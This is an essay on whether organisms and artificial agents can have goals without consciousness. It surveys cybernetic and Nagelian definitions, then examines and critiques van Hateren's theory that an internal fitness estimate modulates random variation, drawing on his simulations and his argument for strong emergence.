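# Goals without consciousness: internal fitness estimates in organisms and artificial agents

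## What does it mean to say that something has a goal?

Goal-directedness is the tendency of a system to reach or keep a certain outcome across varied starting points and disturbances. A bacterium swims towards a patch of sugar, a thermostat switches on a heater whenever a room cools below 20 °C, and a person who needs food finds one shop shut and goes on to another. All three behave as though they had a goal. Biologists, engineers and philosophers all use the idea of goal-directedness, but they disagree about which things have goals and what having one amounts to.

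Nearly everyone would say the shopper has a goal, and many would hesitate to say the same of the thermostat. The bacterium is harder to judge because sugar affects whether it survives, but it has no brain, and there is little reason to think it pictures the sugar beforehand. Common sense counts living things as goal-directed, as *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) observes, but the concept remains philosophically troublesome. One family of theories holds that the bacterium does have a goal, because every organism carries an internal estimate of its own chances of surviving and reproducing. The fullest version comes from J. H. van Hateren of the University of Groningen. An older theory that doesn't mention survival helps show what such a theory would have to explain.

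### Persistence and plasticity

The older theory came out of wartime engineering. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had been trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would use tracking data to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the short essay they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to that work. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed to ignore what a thing is made of and to study only how its outputs relate to its inputs. It defined behaviour as purposeful when one can interpret it as directed to a final condition, such as contact with a target.

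Rosenblueth and colleagues did not think that every machine is purposeful. A clock runs in an orderly way but does not move towards a final state, and a person can fire a gun at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful, because signals from the target keep correcting its course. Engineers call this negative feedback. The difference between the system's current state and the state it is moving towards controls its output, and the output reduces that difference. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" (from the Greek for "end") for purposeful behaviour controlled in this way. A snake's strike at a frog is not teleological in this sense, because the strike is over before any signal from the frog could alter it.

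During the 1950s and 1960s, Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel developed the idea into a general theory of goal-directed systems, based on two properties. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) defines both. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances within a certain range and so stays on course. A falcon hunting over a field has both properties, because it heads for its prey from wherever it starts and adjusts its flight when the prey moves or a tree gets in the way. Nagel's own example was the water in mammalian blood, which stays at about 90%. When the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it, together restoring the level.

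These definitions were attractive because neither refers to wanting or intending. The same test applies to falcons, kidneys and torpedoes, and anyone can run it by pushing the system off course and watching what happens. The bacterium, the thermostat and the shopper all pass this test.

### Too much and too little

Many people already think a test for having a goal is too permissive if a thermostat passes it, but even less plausible cases pass. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau considers a marble in a bowl. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and returns if you flick it away, so it is both plastic and persistent. A pendulum settling to rest is too. Nagel conceded that a term covering nearly every process would distinguish nothing, so he added a further condition, roughly that the variables governing the system must be independent of one another.

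Bedau considers several ways to make that condition precise and finds that each fails. If the system must have two independent variables, a pendulum qualifies when it hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. If it must have two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob qualifies when there is a magnet beneath it. No one would say that the rubber band or the magnet gives the pendulum a goal. Nagel's last attempt was to require that the system's own structure bring about the balance between disturbance and correction. The Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates a steam engine's speed, meets this requirement because it works only while it is connected to the engine. But a marble in a bowl meets it too, because the bowl returns the marble only while it is in one piece. Bedau concludes that these definitions fail because they make no reference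 to value, meaning what is good or bad. Their failure doesn't prove that no definition could succeed, but it does suggest that complexity was the wrong thing to add.

The definition also has trouble with failure. The philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching at a mousehole from which no mouse ever comes. The cat reaches no outcome, so an outcome can't be what makes a mouse its goal. Nor is it enough that the cat *would* have pounced if a mouse had appeared, because it would also have gone for a bowl of cream, and it was not waiting for cream. Tugby adds a case in which the owner would have turned up with fresh salmon just as the mouse came out, and the cat would have lost interest in the mouse. The cat would not have caught the mouse, but it was still crouching there for one. Neither actual nor hypothetical behaviour seems to determine the goal, so something about the cat's condition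 while it crouches must do so.

### A present state in place of a future one

Looking inside the system also answers the oldest objection to goals, which is that they require a cause that comes later than its effect. According to Rosenblueth and colleagues, teleology was discredited chiefly because people took it to imply this. Suppose a shopper goes out in the afternoon to buy food for dinner. The dinner cannot be what causes her to go, because she will have gone out even if every shop turns out to be shut and there is no dinner.

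The puzzle disappears once one looks at what already exists when the action starts. The shopper remembers an empty fridge and intends to fill it. The thermostat has a setting and a temperature reading. The bacterium has receptors that respond to sugar and a chemical trace of how much sugar was around a moment ago. These cause the action in the ordinary way, from earlier to later. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds this move in two otherwise different accounts. Philosophers who model goals on human action point to the agent's intention. The biologist Ernst Mayr pointed to an evolved program, encoded mainly in the genes, which is there before the process begins. Okasha doubts that genomes work much like programs, because gene activity depends so heavily on surrounding conditions, but the point about timing holds either way. It also explains how something can have a goal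 it fails to reach. A salmon can be heading for its native stream even if the stream has dried up, provided that something in the salmon now is set for that stream.

### Whose goal?

An *apparent goal* is one that an observer finds useful to ascribe but that plays no part in producing the behaviour. The marble's "goal" of reaching the bottom is apparent, because gravity and the shape of the bowl alone cause the marble to roll there. A *genuine goal* helps to cause what the system does, whether or not anyone ascribes it. An inner state that causes behaviour is not enough, because the goal must also belong to the system itself.

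The thermostat fits neither description. Its setting helps cause the heater to switch on, so saying it has a goal is more than an observer's shorthand. But the householder chose 20 °C for their own comfort, and the thermostat would hold the room at 5 °C just as reliably if someone turned the dial down.

*What does Maxwell's demon want from life?* (van Hateren, 2014) makes the same point with a version of the Maxwell's demon thought experiment. An imaginary demon finds out which half of a cylinder a single gas molecule is in, then attaches a weight on the side where the molecule's pressure will lift it. This turns heat into useful work, though resetting the demon's memory uses at least as much work. The paper adds an "anti-demon" that makes the same measurement but attaches the weight on the opposite side, so that work turns into heat. Nothing in the physics favours either one. If the demon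 is a machine, the physicist who designed it decided which kind it would be, so it follows "her goal, not its own goal".

Defenders of the feedback theory will object that the designer is irrelevant. As Tugby notes, a device that came together by accident could still regulate a room's temperature. A device can also be directed at something its designer did not intend, such as a weapon that homes in on innocent people. The objection is right that the designer does not determine which outcome a device is directed at, but it does not settle whether that outcome is a goal *of the device*. An accidental thermostat would have no designer whose goal it could serve, and it is still hard to see how a warm room could matter to it.

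A sceptic could ask why we should credit the bacterium with a goal of its own, when natural selection shaped its receptors much as an engineer shapes a thermostat. The same question applies to human designers; van Hateren remarks in a footnote that one could equally well ask how the physicist came by any consistent goal. A theory of goals therefore has to explain how a goal can start, and his explanation begins with fitness.

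### Fitness and natural selection

*Fitness* here means an organism's present tendency to survive and reproduce. Biologists often measure it afterwards by counting offspring, but the count can differ from the tendency, just as a fair coin can land heads eight times in ten. When a drought dries up the waterholes, each antelope in a herd becomes less likely to survive the season and raise a calf. Its fitness drops before any animal has died, and recovers when the rain comes. An antelope that happens to keep three calves alive through the drought still had low fitness during it. *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized* (van Hateren, 2015) likewise treats fitness as an expected rate that varies from moment to moment. It drops during danger, even if the danger passes without harm, and reaches zero at death.

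Put as a number, fitness *f* is the count of offspring one would expect per typical lifetime at the current rate. If mutation is left aside, the number *n* of organisms of a given type changes according to

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \frac{(f-1)\,n}{\tau}$$

where τ is the typical lifetime. At *f* = 1 the type just replaces itself. If *f* stayed at 1.1 for ten lifetimes, the type would become about 2.7 times as numerous, while at 0.9 it would shrink to about 37% of its starting number. Small differences in tendency compound quickly.

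Natural selection occurs when organisms differ in fitness and pass on their traits. Offspring resemble their parents apart from small random changes, limited food and space keep the total number down, and fitter types come to make up more of the population. Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, calls this a mechanistic process that accounts for the end-directed structures of living things. The future has no influence at any step, because mutations do not arise for their later usefulness and a type spreads because of how it fares now. Organisms still usually suit their surroundings because, as van Hateren (2013) explains in *Active causation and the origin of meaning*, their traits promoted fitness in earlier environments and much of the environment changes slowly. When the climate warms quickly, a thick coat that helped in cold winters is no longer useful.

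Natural selection alone gives organisms only an apparent goal of high fitness. Today's antelope behave in ways that favour survival because lineages that behaved otherwise died out. Saying that antelope aim to survive only summarizes this history. High fitness resulted from the filtering of lineages and played no causal role inside any antelope. Calling survival the purpose of living things does not make the goal genuine either because, as van Hateren points out, it assumes that existing is better than not existing, a value judgement that does not apply to ordinary physical systems. He proposes that an internal estimate of fitness, which itself evolved by selection, can turn the apparent goal into a genuine one.

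### Experience and information processing

The account so far doesn't require the bacterium to feel anything. *Consciousness* is subjective experience, which means there is something it is like to be the system. Information processing, by contrast, is taking in signals, combining them, and acting differently depending on the result. A thermostat does very little of this and a bacterium does more. We can trace the whole path from signal to action in either one without deciding whether it experiences anything.

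The idea of a goal without consciousness is at least coherent, though whether any such goals exist is a separate question. Cognitive scientists, as Okasha notes, routinely attribute representations to parts of the brain or body without supposing that anyone is aware of them. The shopper feels hungry while she compares prices and remembers where the bread is, so it is easy to think that the feeling gives her a goal. CLEA's *A Research Story*, from a research group in Brussels, describes a widespread assumption that goal-directed behaviour needs human consciousness and that everything else is only "apparently" goal-directed. Even Rosenblueth and colleagues traced the concept of purpose to people's awareness of their own voluntary acts, but the origin of a concept does not determine what it applies to, and their own definition leaves awareness out.

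Van Hateren's theory explains goals without consciousness, so it depends on whether an internal estimate of fitness, with no experience behind it, can give an organism a goal of its own. Some philosophers and scientists think that goals of this sort are only useful descriptions. Others, including Barandiaran and Rama in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, ground them in self-maintenance, a system's continual rebuilding of the parts and conditions it needs to exist. The dispute extends to artificial agents, where *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. Robots and language models can show plenty of persistence and plasticity, but so can a thermostat. Whether robots or language models could have goals of their own depends on what, if anything, a bacterium has that a thermostat lacks.

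## How could an internal estimate of fitness give an organism a goal?

In van Hateren's theory, an estimate of fitness steers an organism by controlling how much it changes at random. When the estimate is low, the organism changes a lot, and when it is high, the organism changes little. Over time this tends to keep the organism in forms for which the estimate is high, even though no single change is directed towards them. The mechanism consists of two feedback loops, natural selection and a second loop that van Hateren added.

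### Two loops

The *reproductive loop* is natural selection, by which the traits of fitter organisms become more common. In the basic theory, the amount of random mutation does not depend on how well the organism is doing.

An internal estimate of fitness gives an organism a goal when it is part of a *goal loop*. The loop requires a process inside the organism whose output, the *fitness estimate* (f_est), roughly tracks the organism's fitness *f*. The estimate sets how much the organism varies, the variation alters its fitness, and the estimate changes in turn. *Intrinsic estimates of fitness affect the causal structure of evolutionary change* (van Hateren, 2015) treats this as an additional feedback loop and holds that the estimating process is itself an evolved property of the organism.

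An organism would not have to calculate its fitness to have an internal estimate of it. *The Natural Emergence of (Bio)Semiosic Phenomena* (van Hateren, 2015) compares the process to colour vision, which evolved without any animal knowing about electromagnetism. In a bacterium, signals from receptors for nutrients and toxins would combine with signals of its internal state. This process could be spread throughout the cell's physiology, so there need not be one chemical whose concentration represents fitness, and the estimate would be very hard to find. *A Unifying Theory of Biological Function* (van Hateren, 2017) states that the existence of such an estimate is a conjecture.

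In the drought example, thirst and hunger lower the antelope's f_est. If it has learned where another waterhole is, it walks there. Van Hateren counts this as ordinary control, like a thermostat's, along with every other response whose benefit evolution or learning has already established. The goal loop handles situations that no inherited or learned response fits, as might happen if the other waterhole is dry too. Any change might then help or harm, so the antelope has no basis for preferring one direction to another. But large changes make more sense when f_est is low, because an animal close to death has little to lose by them, whereas a thriving one could lose a great deal. So a low f_est produces large random changes in where the antelope wanders and what it tries to eat, and a high f_est produces small ones.

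In *modulated variability*, another quantity sets the size of random changes but not their direction. Organisms may not need much new machinery for this. Cells already suppress random errors, for instance by proofreading copied DNA, so they could increase variability by suppressing fewer errors.

The goal loop raises the rate of change while the organism is in trouble, before it is determined which variants will survive. By contrast, natural selection can favour a gene that permanently raises the mutation rate only after the gene happens to have produced mutations that helped its carriers survive or reproduce.

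An antelope walking to a waterhole it knows is a textbook case of goal-directed behaviour, both persistent and plastic, but the goal loop does not produce the walk. The loop may have helped to establish the habit, and the thirst that sets the antelope walking can also feed into f_est. But on this theory, the antelope is more than a complicated thermostat because of the part of its behaviour that ordinary control does not determine.

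### Random steps that favour one form

It may seem impossible for random changes to favour anything. A small example shows how they can. Suppose an organism can take two forms, A and B, which might be two diets. In form A its f_est is 2 and in form B it is 0.5. It leaves each form at a rate of 1/f_est, so it leaves A at rate *r*_A = 0.5 and B at rate *r*_B = 2, and whenever it leaves one it ends up in the other. An average stay lasts 2 units of time in A and half a unit in B. The share of its time that it spends in A is

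$$\frac{r_B}{r_A + r_B} = \frac{2}{0.5 + 2} = 0.8$$

or 80%, though no step aimed at A. The organism did not leave B because A was better. It left B because it doesn't stay long in B. Had it left both forms at the same rate, it would have spent half its time in each.

This arithmetic doesn't require f_est to be related to fitness, as van Hateren illustrated with a simulation. He described each organism's heredity by a single number, *h*, and made organisms at every fourth value of *h* slightly larger than the rest. The extra size had no effect on fitness and changed only the mutation rate. Offspring of the larger organisms typically differed from their parents by about 0.5, and offspring of the others by about 3.5. After ten lifetimes, the population was concentrated at every fourth value of *h*, even though mutations had always been as likely to raise *h* as to lower it.

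He calls the rule that sets the mutation rate an implicit goal of the lineage. In the comb case the goal is pointless, and he does not expect to find it in nature. A lineage that uses resources to control its mutation rate for the sake of body size, without gaining anything, will lose out to lineages that don't. The simulation separates the claim that random change gathers a population wherever variability is low, whatever makes it low, from the further claim that only a rule that tracks fitness can survive natural selection for long.

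### Simulated lineages

To test the second claim, van Hateren made populations compete. He first circulated these simulations in 2013 and published them in 2015. With his numbers filled in, the fitness of an organism is

$$f = 3\, e^{-(h-E)^2/50}\; e^{-N/K}$$

*E* is the state of the environment, measured on the same scale as *h*. An organism is perfectly suited to its environment when *h* equals *E*, and its fitness falls as the difference between them grows. *N* is the total number of organisms and *K* is the number the environment can sustain, so the last factor lowers every organism's fitness as the population grows. *E* changed unpredictably, with slow drifts that lasted many lifetimes and abrupt shifts that took much less than one lifetime.

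Each offspring differed from its parent by a random step in *h*, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The width of the curve, λ, serves as the mutation rate. If λ was fixed, a value of about 2 worked best. With a much smaller value, populations could not keep up when *E* changed quickly, and with a much larger one, well-suited types mutated away too soon. In populations with a goal loop, λ followed the rule

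$$\lambda = \frac{2.0 \times 1.8}{f_{\text{est}} + 0.1}$$

The 0.1 stops λ from becoming infinite when f_est is zero. The following values assume that f_est equals *f* and that *N* is half of *K*.

| Distance between *h* and *E* | Fitness *f* | Mutation rate λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 15 | 0.02 | 30 |

An organism that is doing well therefore mutates about as much as one with the best fixed rate, and their rates differ only when the organism is doing badly. Suppose *E* suddenly jumps by 15, so that a well-suited organism becomes poorly suited. An offspring needs a mutation of between 10 and 20 in the right direction to come within 5 units of the new *E*. The chance of that is about 3 in 10 million with λ fixed at 2, and about 12% with λ at 30. Even with the higher λ, half the offspring move the wrong way, many of the others overshoot, and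 an organism this poorly suited has very few offspring.

The risk of mutating is worth taking because a successful variant can multiply, while a failure loses only the variant itself. Ignoring further mutation and crowding, an organism with a fitness of 1.8 would have about 55 descendants after five lifetimes. Once a lineage reaches a high fitness, its mutation rate drops, so its descendants remain similar.

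Van Hateren ran 100 contests in which a population with a modulated rate shared an environment with a population whose rate was fixed, and compared their sizes after 300 and 600 lifetimes. The fixed rates ranged from 0.5 to 3.5. The modulated population did better in every contest. The ratio between the two sizes fluctuated, but the fixed-rate population gradually declined toward extinction, even when its rate was close to the best available.

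The result is clear, but the simulated world is very simple. Van Hateren picked the constants in the rule by hand because they worked well, and he says other rules might work better. No mutation in the model is outright lethal, and estimating fitness uses no resources. The environment also has to vary at more than one speed. If *E* hardly changed, a lineage suited to it would gain little from large mutations.

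Another group found a similar advantage in a different setting. Gorban and Çabukoğlu (2018), in *Basic Model of Purposeful Kinesis*, modelled animals that cannot tell in which direction food lies and simply move about less where they are reproducing well. (Kinesis is undirected movement that speeds up or slows down with local conditions.) Their rule for how fast animals spread out is

$$D = D_0\, e^{-\alpha r}$$

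where *r* is the local rate of population growth, *D*₀ is the speed of spreading when *r* is zero, and α sets how strongly the animals respond. With α at 5, as in most of their runs, animals at *r* = 0.2 spread at 37% of the base speed and animals at *r* = −0.2 at 2.7 times the base speed. When a population following this rule shared a fluctuating food supply with one that spread at a constant speed, the constant-speed population died out.

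Gorban and Çabukoğlu also found that the rule can be a disadvantage for species that reproduce poorly when they are sparse, a pattern biologists call the Allee effect. A small, dense cluster of such animals colonized empty territory more slowly with the rule than without it, because its members rarely left the crowded places where they were doing well. But when the animals spread so fast that a constant-speed population thinned out and vanished, the rule kept the cluster together. Still, an accurate estimate of present success can keep a population from doing better later. Van Hateren's f_est has the same potential problem to the extent that it tracks present conditions. Gorban and Çabukoğlu call the movement "purposeful" only because their model involves optimization, and they make no claim about the animals' own goals.

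### Changes within a lifetime

Mutation changes an organism's descendants, but a goal can belong to a particular antelope or bacterium only if the loop works within its own lifetime. Van Hateren therefore built a second version of the loop in which the organism's behaviour also varies. He uses "behaviour" broadly, to include growth, learning and chemical changes inside a single cell.

Behaviour enters the model as a number *b* that is added to *h*, so that fitness now depends on the distance between *h* + *b* and *E*. Van Hateren (2015), in *Extensive fitness and human cooperation*, illustrates this with body weight. An animal inherits a tendency towards a certain weight, *h*, and can adjust it by eating more or less, *b*, while the environment determines which weight is best at the moment, *E*. If the animal's inherited weight is 50 and the best weight is 56, it does best with *b* at 6.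 In the simulations *b* could range from −10 to 10. A behaviour typically lasted 4 time steps and an organism 100, so there was room for about 25 behaviours in a life. The rule had the same form as before with a smaller constant:

$$\lambda_B = \frac{0.5 \times 1.8}{f_{\text{est}} + 0.1}$$

At an f_est of 2 the typical change in behaviour is 0.43, and at an f_est of 0.5 it is 1.5.

Van Hateren again ran 100 contests between two populations. Both had modulated mutation rates, but only one also had modulated behaviour, so any difference between them came from behaviour. The other population's behaviour varied at a fixed rate, between 0.01 and 0.6. The population with modulated behaviour outperformed the other in every contest, judged by their numbers after 30 and 60 lifetimes. In a further version, organisms plan by simulating their options before acting.

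If every change is random, one might wonder how much f_est really shapes a life or a lineage. A single step reveals very little, because a mutation of size 3 could easily occur under either kind of rule. Van Hateren therefore looked at whole sequences of steps. For each step he divided its probability under the modulated rule by its probability under a fixed rate, then multiplied these ratios together along the sequence. If the modulated rule really produced the steps, each one adds on average

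$$\ln\frac{\lambda_0}{\lambda} - \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\lambda^2}{2\lambda_0^2}$$

to the logarithm of the total, where λ₀ is the fixed rate and λ the modulated one. Take λ₀ as 2. An organism with an f_est of 2.3 has a λ of 1.5, and its step typically multiplies the ratio by only 1.07. An organism with an f_est of 0.5 has a λ of 6, and its step typically multiplies the ratio by about 18. Ten steps like that favour the modulated rule by more than a trillion to one.

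Van Hateren calculated the ratio for 167 simulated lineages. He chose the fixed rate that made the average ratio lowest, to favour the rival hypothesis as much as possible. The ratios still typically rose to very high values, and they rose fastest when fitness was low. The same happened with sequences of behaviours within single organisms.

Organisms with a fixed rate are extremely unlikely to have produced these sequences. He concludes that they could not have, but strictly they could, since a bell curve allows steps of any size. A more serious limitation is that the formula gives zero when λ equals λ₀ and a positive number otherwise. Any variable rule would therefore give a positive result, including the comb rule, or even a rule that raised mutation when things were going *well*. The ratios do establish that f_est helps to cause what the organism does over time, which a genuine goal has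 to do. Whether that is enough to make the goal real is a philosophical question, and the ratios don't show what f_est stands for.

### Perfect estimates and imperfect ones

In all these contests, van Hateren gave the organisms perfect estimates by setting f_est equal to *f*. He points out that his toy organisms could come close to this on their own, because they would only need to register their own type, sense the environment and embody a simple formula. A real antelope would have to simulate itself, its herd, its predators and the weather, so it has to rely on rough rules of thumb, such as hunger and thirst.

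He tested estimates that were somewhat wrong. In separate runs, he raised or lowered the assumed maximum fitness by 10%, raised or lowered the assumed width of the fitness curve by 10%, or made organisms misjudge their distance from *E* by one unit. The results were similar to those with perfect estimates.

Some of these errors change the estimate more than their size suggests. For an organism 5 units from *E*, misjudging the distance by one unit makes the estimate about 20% too high or too low. For one 10 units away, a 10% error in the width makes it wrong by roughly 40%. With all of these errors, however, the estimate still peaks at the right value of *h*, or one unit from it, and falls on both sides. Van Hateren does not report what happens when the estimate is noisy, lags behind events or omits something important, which are the errors one would expect of hunger and thirst.

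The estimate also did not evolve in these contests, since every organism had it from the start. The simulations therefore support only the claim that if organisms have a decent estimate that takes little energy and material, letting it control their variability works better than any fixed rate. The claim that natural selection would produce such an estimate rests on a separate argument. The loop works better the closer f_est comes to *f*, so selection should favour improvements until they use more energy and materials than they bring in. This is plausible, but the argument is weakest for the first, crude version of f_est, which would already have to bring in at least as much as it used.

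The model is also one-dimensional, which makes blind search look easier than it is. When an organism can only move up or down a line, half of all small changes go the right way. A real animal can change in thousands of ways at once, and most of those changes won't relieve a shortage of water. Van Hateren accepts that some kinds of behaviour should vary more than others, depending on what is wrong. He thinks that working out how from first principles would be extraordinarily difficult in realistic cases. He also thinks evolution could readily find a way, but the simulations don't test this.

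### How the estimate comes to be about fitness

*Aboutness* is the property of standing for something else, with the possibility of being wrong about it. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature of the room, and it is wrong if it shows 15 °C when the room is at 20 °C. But people made the thermometer and read it, whereas no one reads an organism's f_est. Without those people, it is hard to see why the thermometer's column of liquid should count as right or wrong about anything.

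Van Hateren approaches the problem through the philosopher Charles Peirce's account of signs. In this account, smoke is a sign of fire because a third element connects them, the idea that smoke usually indicates fire. In van Hateren's version, f_est is the sign, true fitness is what it signifies, and the goal loop takes the place of the connecting idea.

The organism with two forms shows how a loop could do this. Suppose its true fitness is 2 in form A and 0.5 in form B. If its estimates are correct, it spends 80% of its time in A, and its average fitness is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7. If it ignores its estimates and leaves both forms at the same rate, the average is 1.25. If the estimates are swapped, so that f_est is low in A and high in B, the loop runs as before but keeps the organism in B for 80% of the time, and the average is 0.8. Organisms need a fitness of at least 1 to replace themselves,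 so a lineage with correct estimates grows and one with swapped estimates dies out.

The physical process is similar in all three cases. Whether the loop helps or harms the organism depends on whether f_est rises and falls with *f*. This gives f_est a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and selection keeps moving f_est towards that standard. When f_est and *f* diverge, the error is always in f_est, as it was in the thermometer, because *f* is the organism's actual chance of surviving and reproducing.

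Van Hateren's account gives a reasonable basis for saying that f_est is about fitness, even when it mostly follows something simpler. Suppose a bacterium's estimate depends mostly on its glucose receptors. f_est then tracks glucose at least as closely as it tracks fitness, so it may seem arbitrary to say that it stands for one and not the other. The two descriptions differ only when glucose and fitness stop going together. If the glucose starts to come with a poison, an estimate that still tracks glucose will keep the bacterium where it is dying, while one that tracks fitness will not. The loop's benefit depends on how well f_est matches fitness, so the estimate as a whole should be judged by that match. The glucose receptors can still be about glucose, as one component of the estimate.

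Errors can then arise in several ways. A harmless molecule might fit the glucose receptor and briefly raise f_est without providing any food. A new toxin might lower fitness without affecting f_est, because the bacterium has no receptor for it. An estimate can also go out of date when a signal that used to accompany good conditions no longer does. Selection removes such errors only if they reduce fitness more than correcting them would, so we should expect even a well-adapted organism's estimate to be wrong in some situations.

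### Food, oxygen and other sub-goals

High fitness is an odd goal to attribute to a bacterium, and even odder for an antelope, which seems to seek water, grass and mates. In van Hateren's theory these are *sub-goals*, which arise from the structure of f_est. Some of the many inputs to f_est are related. For example, an empty stomach, low blood sugar and a lack of grass nearby all concern food. He expects organisms to have evolved an estimate with separate parts for matters such as food, because evolution or learning can improve separate parts more easily.

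If the food component lowers f_est whenever the antelope is short of food, the antelope's behaviour varies more when it is hungry and settles down when it has eaten. It therefore comes to spend more time behaving in ways that keep it fed. This is the same process as in the example with A and B, applied to one component of the estimate. The sub-goal depends on which states raise f_est and which lower it, so being fed counts as a goal and being hungry as something to avoid.

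The variation can occur somewhere other than the part that is failing. Van Hateren gives the example of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. If a chemical interferes with it, the body detects the low oxygen level and adjusts breathing to compensate, which is ordinary control. If this doesn't fully make up the shortfall, the low oxygen also lowers f_est, and the animal's behaviour becomes more variable in general. The animal may eventually find, by chance, a less energetic way of life that it can sustain on the oxygen it has. Its f_est then recovers, its variability drops, and the new habits persist. The haemoglobin is still impaired, but the animal has got round the problem without having to identify it.

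A component may also raise f_est for something that does the organism no good, and the organism will then pursue it just as it pursues food. Van Hateren says that such sub-goals can only be transient, since selection or learning will eventually remove them. He sees a particular risk in humans, whose sub-goals are so flexible that f_est could drift well away from fitness. He thinks our species must have evolved checks against this, because a lasting tendency to drift would have led to extinction. But our ancestors' survival shows at most that these checks worked in their environments, and "transient" on an evolutionary timescale may mean thousands of years.

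## Is such a goal real, or a useful way of describing the organism?

Even if organisms do carry a fitness estimate that controls how much they vary, one could still call the antelope's goal a convenient summary and say that its receptors, its nerves and some luck do all the work. Van Hateren puts the choice as whether goals are a "mere consequence" of an organism's physiology or add something extra. He thinks they add something, and he argues for this most fully in *A mechanism that realizes strong emergence* (van Hateren, 2021). The argument has nine steps, which come down to three premises:

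1. The estimate changes what the organism does in the long run, because the organism lingers in forms that give a high f_est and soon leaves forms that give a low one.
2. These changes tend to raise the organism's later fitness, and they do so only because f_est matches *f*.
3. The match between f_est and *f* is therefore a cause of later fitness, and its causal power goes beyond that of the physical parts that realise it.

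If all three are true, high f_est is a goal of the organism itself, and a complete list of the world's causes would have to include it.

The simulated lineages already support the claim about long-run behaviour. The example with forms A and B illustrates the claim about matching, because the same loop helped an organism with correct estimates and harmed one with swapped estimates.

To show that the match is a cause, van Hateren uses a standard scientific test of changing one thing to see whether another changes. If an organism's estimate improves, its fitness gradually rises, because the estimate controls how long it stays in each form. A weather forecast, by contrast, can improve without affecting the weather. He adds that later fitness changes only if the match does, which is too strong, because a long drought lowers an antelope's later fitness however well its estimate tracks the drought.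 But he needs only the claim that the benefit of the loop depends on the match, which is hard to dispute.

### Do the physical parts already do all the causing?

The premise about extra causal power is much more controversial. Philosophers call a property of a system *weakly emergent* if it could in principle be derived from a complete account of the system's parts, and *strongly emergent* if it could not. Davies (2006), in *The problem of what exists*, notes that people often dismiss strong emergence as inconsistent with how causes work at the smallest scale, an objection he traces to the philosopher Jaegwon Kim.

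Suppose that during a dry month an antelope tries one plant after another and settles on a shrub that keeps it alive. Each bite has physical causes in the antelope's nerves and muscles, including some chance molecular events. If these causes account for every bite, they account for the whole month's feeding. The match between f_est and *f* then either has no effect on what the antelope eats or is a second, redundant cause of it.

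Van Hateren replies that nothing is caused twice, because neither the antelope's physiology nor the match between f_est and *f* is enough alone. The physiology makes the antelope linger where f_est is high, but lingering there helps the antelope only if f_est matches *f*. The match has no effect unless the physiology acts on f_est.

Van Hateren then appeals to randomness. Many philosophers hold that any physical event with a sufficient cause has a sufficient *physical* cause. He accepts this for deterministic processes. In the goal loop, however, chance events and the rule that sets their size keep affecting each other. After many rounds, he argues, no one could divide the result into a caused part and an uncaused part, even in principle. Rebuilding all the parts would not reproduce the result either, because the random steps would come out differently. He concludes that the match is a non-material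 cause, though still a physical one if "physical" covers everything that arises from physical events.

Van Hateren's point about double causing is sound, but his argument from randomness is too weak to support his conclusion. A gambler who doubles her stake after every loss also combines chance with a rule. Each spin changes her stake, which determines how much she can win or lose on the next one. Rebuilding the casino would not let anyone recreate her evening, and how well her rule suits the odds affects how she does. Yet the wheel, the payouts and her rule fix the probability of every possible evening, so the fit between her rule and the odds has no additional effect. Likewise, the antelope's present state and surroundings fix the probability of each next step, and knowing how well f_est matches *f* would not change that probability. Van Hateren points out that the match also depends on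 how the environment will vary in future, but the future environment will also affect the antelope through physical events.

Van Hateren's own simulations raise another problem. A computer normally produces "random" numbers from a deterministic formula, so a program restarted with the same seed repeats every step. He says that emergence in a deterministic version of his system may be only weak. The loop would still give simulated organisms the same advantage, so the supposed extra power makes no difference to what the loop achieves.

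In *Active causation and the origin of meaning*, van Hateren took no position on where the randomness comes from. His later argument depends on events that nothing determines. He defends these partly by citing a calculation about a single electron at the edge of the visible universe. Not knowing the electron's position makes the motion of molecules here unpredictable within a tiny fraction of a second. But unpredictable motion can still be fully determined. Quantum events are a better candidate for real randomness, though they don't help with the gambler example.

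A genuine goal may not need this premise. Whether a key fits a lock is a relation between two objects, and it affects whether the door opens, even though the shapes of the metal fully determine the outcome. The match between f_est and *f* could be a cause in the same way. Van Hateren would find this unsatisfactory, because he distinguishes things with causal power of their own from things that are objective but could be left out of a complete list of causes. He puts fitness itself in the second group, along with the structure of the weather. But a tornado destroys houses even when nobody observes it, so if the antelope's goal is as real as a tornado, it is more than an observer's shorthand.

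### What does fitness add?

A genuine goal must also belong to the organism, and the comb simulation makes it less clear why that should depend on fitness. The comb rule tied mutation to a useless difference in body size, yet van Hateren calls it an implicit goal. If he is right, any score that controls variability creates a goal, and fitness only determines which goals last.

The best answer is that the comb rule isn't an estimate of anything, so it can't be mistaken, and a lineage that settles somewhere else comes to no harm, whereas an antelope whose f_est is badly wrong may die as a result. Fitness therefore gives the organism a stake in the outcome as well as making the goal stable.

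This answer requires a change to the theory. Van Hateren equates the value an organism attaches to a goal with how strongly the loop attracts the organism towards it. By that measure, the comb lineages value their favoured positions too. He would do better to deny that the comb rule is a goal, and to require a score whose accuracy affects whether the organism survives or reproduces. Part of the explanation would then be that organisms can die, which is the starting point of theories based on self-maintenance.

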